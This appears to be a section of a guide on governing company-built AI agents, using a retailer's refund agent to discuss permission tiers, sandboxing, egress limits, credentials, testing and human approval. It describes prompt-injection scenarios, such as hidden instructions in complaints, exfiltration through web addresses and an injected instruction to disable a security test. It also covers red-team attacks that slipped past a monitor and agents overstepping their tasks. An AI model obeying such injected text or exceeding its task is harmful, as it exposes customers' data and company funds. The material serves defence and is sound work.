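When a company lets an agent start without approval, nobody has checked what the builder intends or how the agent behaves, so the platform itself has to limit the harm the agent can do. Version A belongs in the low-risk tier because it can write only drafts and open only the order it is handling. Both limits have to be in place before the builder starts work, and the builder must not be able to switch them off.

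### Limits that hold whatever the cause

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways an agent can do harm. A user may ask for something harmful, out of malice or carelessness; the model may do something nobody asked for; or an outsider may attack the agent, for instance through prompt injection. A limit in the agent's environment works against all three. For example, an agent can't leak a password that never enters the environment where it runs.

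A written prohibition, such as a $50 limit that exists only in version B's instructions, is much weaker. Superhuman, which sells AI tools for office work, tells its customers that such an instruction is "a guideline, not a boundary", because the agent still has full access to every connected account. It advises them to remove the connector, the link that lets the agent read from or act in another system. A staff policy has the same weakness, since it restrains only people who know about it and choose to follow it.

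Training a model to resist attacks makes them less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the defences. An attacker could easily make 100 attempts by sending complaints to a retailer.

The low-risk tier also has to suit people who can't judge what an agent is about to do. Anthropic's coding agent asks software developers to approve some commands, because developers can read them. The company doesn't expect general office workers to do the same, and advises administrators to give them a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions.

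### What the agent can see and do

Microsoft and Anthropic both describe such limits in detail. Because they also sell the products that enforce them, their accounts are good evidence of what an administrator can configure but weak evidence of how much harm the settings prevent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets staff build agents with little or no code. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is an office agent that works with a person's files, browser and connected applications.

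An agent should have access only to what the person using it can already see. If a payroll manager builds an agent to answer questions about holiday policy, and it runs on the manager's own login, anyone who asks it the right question might learn a colleague's salary. Microsoft (2026) lists this fault among ten misconfigurations it has seen in real companies.

Sources disagree on how often the fault arises by default. Microsoft says that tools in Copilot Studio normally use the credentials of the person asking, but that some default to the builder's. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* describes the builder's credentials as the general default for a tool's connection. A company can check its own platform by signing in as a junior employee and asking the agent for a file that the employee can't open.

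Even with the correct setting, an agent that searches a document site can expose files that someone shared too widely, because it inherits the site's permissions, as Microsoft's *Configure SharePoint Site Access and Sharing Controls for Agents* warns. A salary spreadsheet in an open folder may have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent that searches the folder for "pay" will find it in seconds.

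Restricting the agent to reading or drafting limits the damage from wrong actions. Clinton explains that Cowork's administrators can remove single actions from a connector, so that an agent can, say, search records but not delete them. Removing an action is a stronger control than asking for permission each time. Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes a file, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, but a hurried employee can click "Allow". Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may be able to use it to delete the same record, even if the connector has no delete action. The low-risk tier should therefore leave both out unless they run somewhere with nothing valuable to delete.

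Approved connectors limit which systems an error or an attack can reach. In Cowork, an administrator enables a connector for the company, and each user then authorises it for their own account. Microsoft's *Agent Security Playbook* describes how administrators can also rule out some dangerous combinations of connectors in advance. They sort connectors into "business" and "non-business" groups, and Microsoft's platform can then stop data passing from one group to the other, for example from an internal document site to a social network.

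The list of connectors does little to restrict an agent that can also send requests directly to any web address. Microsoft found agents doing this, often because a builder had copied a sample or wanted to test something quickly. It advises companies to allow such requests only in development environments.

### Where the agent runs and what can leave

A sandbox limits the damage from any code the agent writes and runs, because the sandbox contains no production systems or credentials. But a useful agent still has to read someone's email or calendar, which normally requires a credential.

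Cowork's cloud sessions handle this with a proxy, a server outside the sandbox. The agent sends the proxy a request to read the inbox. The proxy adds the real credential, forwards the request to the email system and returns the result. As Clinton explains, the credential never enters the sandbox, so an attacker who took over the whole sandbox could not steal it. The attacker could still misuse the inbox through the proxy while the session lasted. Anthropic says that isolation limits where code runs but does not limit what Claude reads or does through its connectors.

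Good isolation can also replace many approvals. When Anthropic put its coding agent in a sandbox that allowed changes only inside the working folder and blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic also reports several containment failures in which established isolation software worked but the parts Anthropic had built around it failed. A company setting up a low-risk tier would probably do better to use proven isolation software than to write its own.

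Egress control limits data leaks by restricting which outside destinations an agent can send data to. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, provided all traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure.

Approving a destination on the list approves everything an agent can do there, so Anthropic now advises treating each entry as a grant of capabilities. If a retailer permits a file-storage service, an attacker may be able to make the agent upload files to the attacker's own account on it. The list may also cover less than an administrator assumes. According to Anthropic's guide for companies that use Cowork, the egress rules don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors. An agent restricted to three websites may still be able to email anyone through a connector.

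### Finding agents, limiting their use and stopping them

The inventory is the company's register of its agents, and it limits how long a forgotten agent can go on doing harm. Microsoft points out that people or attackers can still call a published agent that has been idle for weeks, and that agents may keep running after their owners leave the company. The platform should add each agent to the inventory when someone creates it, because a form that staff fill in later will miss careless builders' agents. The platform can record the owner, connectors and tier automatically, so the builder only has to supply the purpose, for which one sentence is enough in this tier.

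Logs can help a company stop harm sooner and identify the people affected, though they don't prevent it. Cowork can send a company's security team a record of every tool the agent uses, with the user's name, the details of the request and whether it succeeded. In July 2026 Clinton said that Cowork activity was missing from the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records for audits. Anthropic has since added it. The logs can also create a risk, because Cowork's monitoring stream includes the text of users' requests by default. For a refund agent, that text could contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the retailer has to restrict who can read it.

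Spending limits cap the cost of an agent that gets stuck in a loop or that an attacker sets running. Pan argues in *Golden Paths for AI Agents* that a monthly budget alert comes too late and that the platform should enforce the limit in real time, at a gateway that handles every model call. Cowork has spending limits for groups, according to Tech Edition's *Claude Cowork expands into shared workplace infrastructure*. A company would probably also want a smaller cap on each agent, since one runaway agent could otherwise use up a department's allowance in a night.

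The same approach can limit how much an agent reads. *AI agent security* (Freeman, 2025) gives the example of an agent that normally opens 10 records an hour and suddenly tries to open 10,000. The platform could automatically slow it down or suspend it. Suppose the retailer has two million customers and each clerk handles about 60 complaints a day. A cap of 100 orders per clerk per day would rarely interrupt work and would limit a leak through one clerk's session to 100 customers, even if the restriction to a single order failed.

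An off switch limits how long any other failure can last, so it has to work on agents that are already running. In Cowork, one setting disables connectors for every user at once, including in active sessions, and administrators can also cut off a single group or stop one connector from making changes. But Anthropic notes that changes to Cowork's network rules take effect only in new sessions, so if an administrator removed a dangerous website from the list of allowed sites during an attack, the session under attack could still reach it. The security team should test the off switch on a live agent before they need it.

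### Why read-only agents can still do harm

A company cannot undo a disclosure the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. It cannot make someone forget a colleague's medical record they have read, and a stranger who has a copy of the customer database can sell it repeatedly.

In an example from Microsoft, someone on a support team connects a help desk agent to an internal database so that it can look up customer information. The builder then turns off the sign-in requirement, reasoning that only colleagues have the link. Although the agent only answers questions, anyone who obtains the link can query the customer data. By Microsoft's count, this agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations the company lists.

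A read-only agent can send data out if it can open web pages, because a web address can carry information. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to visit an address on the attacker's site that ends with the customer's name and phone number. When the agent opens the page, the attacker's server records the address. Cowork's web-fetching tool opens only addresses that appear in search results or that the user has supplied, which should make this harder.

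Read-only access is a sensible limit on an agent's actions, but the company has to decide separately how much the agent may read and where its output can go.

### Microsoft's three zones

Microsoft combines many of these controls into zones. Microsoft's *Implement a zoned governance strategy* defines them as follows:

| Zone | Who builds | What they build | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, citizen development | Anyone | Agents for personal and team productivity | Read-only, private, only Microsoft 365 and Power Platform connectors, the user's own access |
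| 2, partnered development | Trained staff whom IT has approved | Agents for other teams and departments | Environments and reviews that IT manages |
| 3, professional development | Professional developers | Critical agents for the whole company | Formal development process and the strongest security |

*Agent Lifecycle Management and Governance* (Bhusal and Meer, 2026) explains how Zone 1, the low-risk tier, can work without a reviewer. The platform automatically sends each new builder to a personal environment, a separate workspace where the administrator has already turned off sharing and restricted the connectors. Builders don't have to find this environment themselves or know that it exists.

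Microsoft has also proposed a looser version. Microsoft's *Evolving Governance*, a webinar for administrators, sets out two default configurations for what it calls the safe innovation zone:

| Setting | Shared environment | Personal environment |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Microsoft's own standard ones | All |
| Who can use the agent | Everyone in the environment | Only its builder |
| Agents that act on their own | Blocked | Allowed |
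| Whose access the agent uses | The user's | The user's |

The proposal allows an agent to do a little for many people or a lot for one person. Shared agents with limited capabilities are a reasonable low-risk tier. Personal agents are harder to justify, because having a single user does little to limit the harm. An autonomous agent with every connector could read an email from a stranger, open its builder's confidential files and send them out, a combination that Meta's Rule of Two forbids. If the builder is a finance director, the loss could be very large. A company that waives approval for personal agents should still limit their connectors and actions.

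Neither configuration exists until someone sets it up. The webinar warns that without these safeguards every environment behaves like the middle zone, where agents have wide capabilities and are supposed to get some oversight. A company that switches the product on without setting up the safeguards may therefore have agents with wide capabilities and no oversight.

Microsoft's IT department runs a setup close to the stricter version of Zone 1. According to *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, employees can build agents without review if the agents only retrieve knowledge, and IT takes an agent down if someone reports a problem with it. The department relies on years of work on data labels and permissions, which a company starting today may not have done.

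### Choosing the data, the audience and the response at a limit

The hardest choice is probably how much data to allow. Microsoft's IT department labels information as public, general, confidential or highly confidential, and restricts where the top two classes can go. *Zones and Tiers*, an independent adaptation of Microsoft's zones for financial firms, is stricter and keeps all production customer data out of Zone 1. This ban is simple to enforce and suits a bank, but for the retailer it would exclude version A, along with most agents that could help its clerks.

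A useful alternative is to limit how many records an agent can reach, because the harm from a leak depends on that number as well as on how sensitive the records are. An agent that sees one confidential order at a time can do far less damage than one that can search a million documents labeled "general", some of which are surely mislabeled.

Sharing an agent adds another risk, because colleagues may trust it more than the builder, who knows its weaknesses, would. Agents that staff build in Microsoft 365 Copilot start out private, but Microsoft's default setting lets every user share theirs with the whole company. Administrators should change that setting before they open the platform, since a later restriction doesn't affect agents that staff have already shared. Microsoft's IT department caps sharing at 10 people for some agents in personal environments. This seems a good compromise, because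 it lets a small team try an agent without letting it quietly become a company-wide service.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a builder can share the files behind an agent along with the agent, and a colleague who later loses access to the agent keeps access to the files. In a low-risk tier, sharing an agent should never give anyone new access to files.

What happens when builders run into these limits affects whether they stay on the paved road. Copilot Studio warns a builder who turns off the sign-in requirement, once during design and again at publication, but the builder can ignore both warnings unless an administrator has blocked the option. Microsoft 365 Copilot handles company-wide sharing better. If an administrator has disabled it, the builder sees the option greyed out with a short explanation, and an administrator can still approve and deploy the agent.

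When the platform refuses an action, it should state the limit, offer the nearest permitted alternative and link to a form for requesting more permissions. If a builder tries to add a "send email" action, for example, the platform could offer "save draft" and a request form with the agent's details already filled in. Pan recommends obligations such as a security review and a tighter budget for builders who still want to leave the paved road.

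### Setting up version A

Under Microsoft's definitions, Version A would go to Zone 2 rather than Zone 1 and wait for IT. Several clerks share it, it reads from the retailer's order system, and it saves drafts in the helpdesk software, which is technically a write action.

The retailer can still let the experiment start at once if the platform team has already built a connector to the order system, reviewed it thoroughly and put it on the approved list. The helpdesk software, rather than the agent, supplies the connector with the order number for the open case. The agent therefore can't retrieve a different order, even if a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to look one up. Any later agent that needs to read a single order can use the same connector without another review.

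| Control | Setting for version A | What version A cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The clerk's own permissions, and only the order in the open case | Search for customers or open another order |
| Actions | Save a draft in the open case | Send a reply, pay a refund, edit an account or delete anything |
| Connectors | Helpdesk, single-order lookup and refund policy | Reach the payment system, email or staff records |
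| Sandbox | No production credentials inside | Reveal a password or key |
| Egress | No web access or outside destinations | Send data to an attacker |
| Inventory | Automatic entry, with the builder as owner | Run without a named owner |
| Logs | Every order opened and every draft saved | Open an order without leaving a record |
| Usage limits | $10 and 100 orders per clerk per day | Run up a large bill or read orders in bulk |
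| Off switch | Available to the helpdesk manager and the security team | Continue after either has stopped it |

The builder can change the agent's instructions, tone and model (from an approved list) as often as they like, because none of these changes affects the last column. They can also test the agent on invented complaints before any clerk sees it.

The table doesn't cover what the draft says. Version A might promise a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or a customer's hidden instruction might get it to include a link to a fake payment page. The platform can strip links from drafts automatically, but only a clerk is likely to notice the false promise. If the clerks later ask for routine replies to go out unchecked, the builder can't arrange it, because the connector has no "send" action.

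## What a higher-risk agent needs before launch

Version B of the refund agent answers customers and pays refunds of up to $50 without anyone checking first. It can't do this on the low-risk platform, because the connectors there have no "send" or "pay" action. Before the retailer adds those actions, it needs evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes and how much a mistake or an attack could cost. Version C, which can refund any amount and edit accounts, needs stronger evidence.

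OpenAI's security guide describes most of the controls a company would want at this stage, but it doesn't sort them into tiers. A company could reasonably give the middle tier every control that caps the loss, since those take little extra work once the platform team has built them. The top tier would add controls that require specialists or a lot of staff time.

| Control | Middle tier, such as version B | Extra for the top tier, such as version C |
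|---|---|---|
| Owner and task limits | A named manager and a one-page statement | A senior executive accepts the remaining risk in writing |
| Threat model (how the agent could fail or an attacker could misuse it) | The builder completes a template | Security specialists write it and examine combinations of actions |
| Identity | The agent's own account, with credentials that expire quickly | A separate credential for each type of dangerous action |
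| Limits | Caps that the payment system enforces | A block on dangerous actions the task doesn't need |
| Ordinary test cases | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| Tests with malicious content | A standard set of attacks | Outside testers who adapt their attacks to the agent |
| Approval by a person | Refunds above the cap | Every large refund and account change, with regular checks on the approvers |
| Release | A small share of customers first | More stages, with a new decision at each |
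| Stop-and-recover plan | A tested off switch and a named responder | A full rehearsal before launch |

### A named owner and written task limits

The owner should be someone who can change or stop the agent and who will have to explain any losses. For version B, the head of customer service is a better choice than the developer who built it, because how generous to be with refunds is a business decision.

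The owner also writes down what the agent may do. A list of permitted systems and amounts isn't enough, because OpenAI's invoice agent could stay within those limits and still renew the document-signing contract. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent, however, might treat the renewal as part of its job and pay.

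OpenAI's remedy is to restrict the agent's authority to its assigned task of paying invoices and to require separate approval for any new commitment. The company using the agent could enforce much of this in its payment system, for instance by accepting only payments that match an existing purchase order. The renewal has no purchase order, so the system would reject the payment regardless of the agent's reasoning.

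The refund agent could make a similar mistake. A customer might offer to drop a legal claim over a faulty heater in return for $40. The amount is under version B's cap, but accepting the offer would settle a legal dispute. Version B's task statement should say that the agent refunds orders under the published policy and passes anything involving injury, legal threats or negotiation to a clerk. A filter outside the agent could catch the obvious cases before the agent reads them.

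### Threats, credentials and payment limits

A threat model describes how untrustworthy input could lead to serious harm and what would stop it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a code repository contains text instructing a coding agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent may try to obey, but it can only propose code, and the repository's rules block the change, so nothing harmful reaches production. For version B, the untrustworthy input is mainly the customer's message.

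| What could go wrong | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| A false complaint persuades the agent to pay | The $50 cap and the daily total |
| A customer with a $200 claim receives four $50 refunds | A cap on each order that counts earlier refunds |
| The agent retries after a delay and pays twice | The payment system rejects a second refund for the same item |
| A hidden instruction asks for another customer's address | The agent can open only the current order and reply only to the address on it |
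| Malicious text in the agent's memory affects later customers | The platform clears the memory after each case |
| An attacker steals the agent's credential | The credential works for one order and expires within minutes |

All of these limits work even if an attacker has completely fooled the agent.

The last one depends on giving the agent its own identity. Version A uses the access of the clerk who is running it, but version B works with no clerk signed in. If version B used a clerk's login, it could do everything that clerk can, and the payment logs would not show whether the clerk or the agent had paid a refund. Kaganovich and Chuvakin advise companies to give each agent a unique account so that they can trace every action to the agent that took it.

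OpenAI describes how such an agent can get short-lived credentials. When a complaint arrives, the system creates a task and a token recording who started the task and what it permits. The agent's software exchanges the token for a narrower credential, which for version B might allow one refund on one order within ten minutes. A thief could do little with that credential, whereas a stolen permanent password to the payment system could cost the retailer up to $5,000 a day until someone noticed.

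The payment system should also check each refund itself. It can confirm that the order exists and that the money is going back to the card used to pay for it, which removes much of the motive for theft. Some companies add a second AI model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. OpenAI warns that such a review should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

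### How many test cases are enough

These limits cap the damage, but the retailer still needs to know how often version B gets ordinary refunds wrong. It can run the agent on past complaints with a dummy payment system and have staff check the results. A serious error might be paying a refund the policy clearly rules out, or refusing one the customer is owed. The retailer should count wrongful refusals even though they cost it nothing directly.

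Suppose the agent makes no serious errors in n independent cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of handling 300 cases without a mistake. If the retailer's agent does so, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%. When a test finds no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the highest plausible error rate.

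The table assumes that version B pays 10,000 refunds a month and that checking a test case takes two minutes.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Time to check them | Wrong refunds a month at that rate | Maximum cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 | 2 hours | 500 | $25,000 |
| 1% | About 300 | 10 hours | 100 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 100 hours | 10 | $500 |

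For version B, 300 cases are probably enough. A 1% error rate would mean about 100 wrong refunds a month, costing at most $5,000. The real figure should be lower because many refunds will be below $50. At about 330 refunds a day, the $5,000 daily limit keeps the average near $15, so 100 wrong refunds would cost about $1,500. Testing another 2,700 cases would take 90 more hours and wouldn't improve the agent. Version C is different because one wrong $4,000 refund costs as much as 80 wrong $50 refunds.

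The calculation works only if the cases are independent and representative. Three hundred complaints about the same faulty kettle are closer to one case than to 300, and complaints from June may be a poor guide to the returns that follow Christmas. With one serious error in 300 cases, the retailer could conclude only that the rate is below about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault, the retailer needs new cases, because the developer has adjusted the agent to the old ones.

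### Testing against deliberate attack

Even 3,000 error-free cases are weak evidence that an agent can withstand deliberate attack, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one complaint in 100,000 contains wording that gets an improper refund. A random test of 3,000 complaints has about a 97% chance of missing it, but a fraudster who discovers the wording can use it every time.

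The retailer therefore needs testers who try to break the agent and learn from each attempt. Their attacks might include hidden text, forged receipts and fake messages from a manager. OpenAI advises tracing each attack to the affected system to confirm that the limit holds there. Testers can also bypass the agent and use its credential to request a $51 refund or a second refund on the same order.

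The retailer should keep some attacks secret from the builders. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test of an automatic check that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the check and shared some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic could not tune the check to the secret attacks, the improvement probably extends to others like them.

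An agent that blocks every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models with the check switched on. If all 720 were independent, this would suggest an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate for attacks of this kind. But the ten runs of each scenario are closely related, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of how the current one would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

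*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining risk of prompt injection to the way agents read trusted instructions and untrusted text together. Good results against attacks therefore do not justify loosening the retailer's payment limits on version B.

### How well people catch an agent's errors

A company can have a person approve an agent's actions to catch what the tests missed, but this takes a lot of staff time. If an agent prepares 500 refunds a day and a clerk spends two minutes on each, the approvals take nearly 17 hours, or more than two full shifts. Human approval also works less well than many companies probably assume.

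In an experiment for Anthropic, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the firm replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

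Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people protecting real systems may be more careful. Still, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, though many of these are presumably harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

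People also tend not to notice when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

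Expert reviewers tend to catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

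Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set rules that allowed, prohibited or required permission for actions such as spending money. Its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower, mostly because people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since one of the seven actions was phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The result gives the retailer a reason to block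 the agent from changing customers' email addresses instead of asking a clerk each time.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to refund clerks, because controlled studies of oversight use mostly artificial tasks (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). A rough calculation can still indicate which refunds are worth checking. If a clerk costs $20 an hour, a two-minute approval costs about $0.67. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the clerk catches 44% of those, each approval saves an average of 0.44% of the refund's value, so checking saves money only on refunds above about $150. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $490.

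On these figures, having a clerk approve each $50 refund costs more than it saves, which supports letting version B pay these refunds automatically. Having a clerk approve a $4,000 refund is worth the time, even if the clerk is often inattentive. Fraudsters probably prefer large refunds, which would make approval worthwhile at somewhat lower amounts than calculated.

### What makes approval more reliable

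Reviewers approve fewer unsafe actions when they can see the relevant evidence, which accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Stating the consequence in plain words was associated with a further reduction and faster decisions, though the size of this extra benefit is very uncertain. A confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so every claim in it should link to the evidence.

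*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handle files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information, often because it showed a command but not what it would do. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it.

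For a large refund, the approval screen could show the complaint, the order, the policy rule and any earlier refunds to the same customer. Above them, it could state what the refund would do, for example "Pays $4,000 to a card that was not used for this order".

A better display does not guarantee better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a web-browsing agent's display to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants in the final test found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than they had been with the old display.

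The retailer could also ask clerks to decide on a large refund before they see the agent's recommendation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system if they saw its decision before forming their own. They also propose deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and training reviewers to recognise fatigue. They base these proposals on earlier research into automation and did not test them on agents.

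Whichever methods it chooses, the retailer should measure how well its approvers perform. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that must be validated like any other. The retailer can plant bad refunds in the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerks stop. It should also count the good refunds they reject, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

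Showing clerks their results may help too. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the improvement.

### Releasing in stages and rehearsing a stop

The clerk-approved version of the refund agent is a good first stage. For a few weeks, clerks decide each refund on their own, then compare their decision with the agent's proposal. This gives the retailer realistic test cases without letting the agent pay anyone. Version B could then handle 5% of complaints with a daily limit of $250, and take on more if the results are good.

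OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate" before each expansion of an agent's access. The team documents how the agent could fail, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval. It also confirms that monitoring and recovery can support the change. A small first stage limits the loss from faults that the tests missed, but it reveals less about fraud, because fraudsters may not notice the agent until it handles most complaints.

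The plan for stopping an agent has to cover its credentials too. OpenAI explains that ending a task may leave a credential that another service still accepts, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. It recommends that companies rehearse an incident that includes an attempted transfer of sensitive data before they give an agent broad autonomy.

For version B, a tester could send a burst of false refunds through a copy of the payment system while the team times its own response. If the agent can pay one $50 refund a second, it reaches the $5,000 daily limit in 100 seconds. Nobody is likely to notice and react that quickly, so the team has to rely on the limit to cap the first day's losses and can use the off switch to prevent more when the limit resets the next day.

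The plan should also name the people who will try to reverse payments and contact affected customers, and state what has to happen before the agent can restart. While the agent is off, clerks have to take over about 330 refunds a day, which is 11 hours of work at two minutes each. If the retailer has reassigned those clerks, managers may be reluctant to use the off switch.

### Legal minimums in the EU and for US banks

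A company's own tiers don't change its legal duties. The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. An agent that only ranks job applications could therefore look harmless under the company's scheme and still be high-risk in law. Version B probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because refunds for ordinary purchases aren't in any of those fields.

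According to Syed and colleagues, high-risk systems will need technical documentation, data governance, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. They will also need a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the rules, and an entry in an EU database. Mitchell and colleagues write that human oversight requires people to be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much. The experiments on approval suggest that staying alert to this tendency will be hard.

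Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

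Two lighter duties already apply. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which for the retailer would sensibly include training the clerks who approve refunds. The Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, include a duty to disclose that someone is dealing with a machine. Syed and colleagues report that the European Commission, in non-binding guidelines, interprets this duty broadly enough to cover agents that correspond on a person's behalf. If version B replies to customers in the EU, it should tell them that it is an AI system.

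American banks have no equivalent rules for agents. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) excludes agents in a footnote, which also states that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. Although SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

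For the statistical models it covers, SR 26-2 describes validation before first use as the general practice. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before then, sound practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A bank could sensibly treat its agents the same way, although the guidance doesn't ask it to.

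## Routing requests and granting approval

Version A can start at once and version C needs weeks of testing, so the company needs a way to tell them apart when the request arrives. A company that receives hundreds of requests a month can't hold a meeting about each one. Most published schemes therefore use a short form whose answers determine who, if anyone, reviews the agent.

### What to ask

*Agent Intake*, a template for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools, shows how short such a form can be. It is a preview design and not a record of any firm's practice. Under its *Classification rules reference*, the builder states who will use the agent and answers six questions:

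- Does it initiate, recommend or approve a financial transaction?
- Does it deal directly with customers?
- Can it run without a human checkpoint or routine monitoring?
- Does it use non-public personal information?
- Does it use material non-public information, such as unannounced results that could move a share price?
- Does it move data across national borders?

"Not sure" counts as a yes. If every answer is no and only the builder will use the agent, a single sponsor can approve it with one click. According to *Maker Quick Start*, the builder's part takes about three minutes and the sponsor typically replies within three business days. Security and privacy reviewers join if there are one or two yeses or if a whole team will use the agent. Legal, compliance and model-risk reviewers also join if there are three yeses, if the whole firm will use the agent, or if any material non-public information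 is involved.

Version A would not qualify for the quick path because several clerks use it and it reads customers' details. Version B would need all five kinds of reviewer. But counting yeses gives every question equal weight, so an agent that pays a finance director's invoices unsupervised might get only two yeses and skip the legal review, although it could lose far more than version B. Unsupervised payments alone should trigger a deep review, unless the payment system caps the total.

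American universities have tested a comparable form for research on people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes a pilot from 2014 to 2017 in which an online form determined whether a study was exempt from full ethics review. Ten universities supplied 542 studies, which their ethics boards also judged independently. The form took less than 15 minutes on average. It produced a result for 264 studies, and that result matched the board's for 81% of them. It flagged most of the others because they involved concerns such as vulnerable participants, or because researchers seemed to misunderstand terms like "human subjects".

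At least 10 of the roughly 50 disagreements arose because a university was stricter than the regulations required, so a disagreement did not necessarily mean the form was wrong. The form's one serious gap was that it did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as drug use, in studies that could also identify participants. The designers added questions about this and clearer definitions. They also moved the disqualifying questions to the front, and in a demonstration a researcher whose study didn't qualify found out in under four minutes. A form for agents could copy all three changes.

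### What the system can check for itself

A builder can't get an answer wrong if the system supplies it. In *Auto-detect playbook*, the company directory provides the builder's name, department, country and manager, who becomes the default sponsor. The system also looks up which workspaces are eligible and whether the company's data policy allows the request. The retailer could check several other answers against the agent's settings:

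| Question | Who answers | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agent? | The company directory | No further check needed |
| What data can it read? | The builder | Compare with its connectors |
| Can it send, pay or delete? | The builder | List the actions switched on |
| Who will use it? | The builder | Compare with its sharing settings |
| What is it for? | The builder | A person reads the description and some of the agent's work |
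| Who suffers if it is wrong? | The builder | A person asks someone in the affected department |

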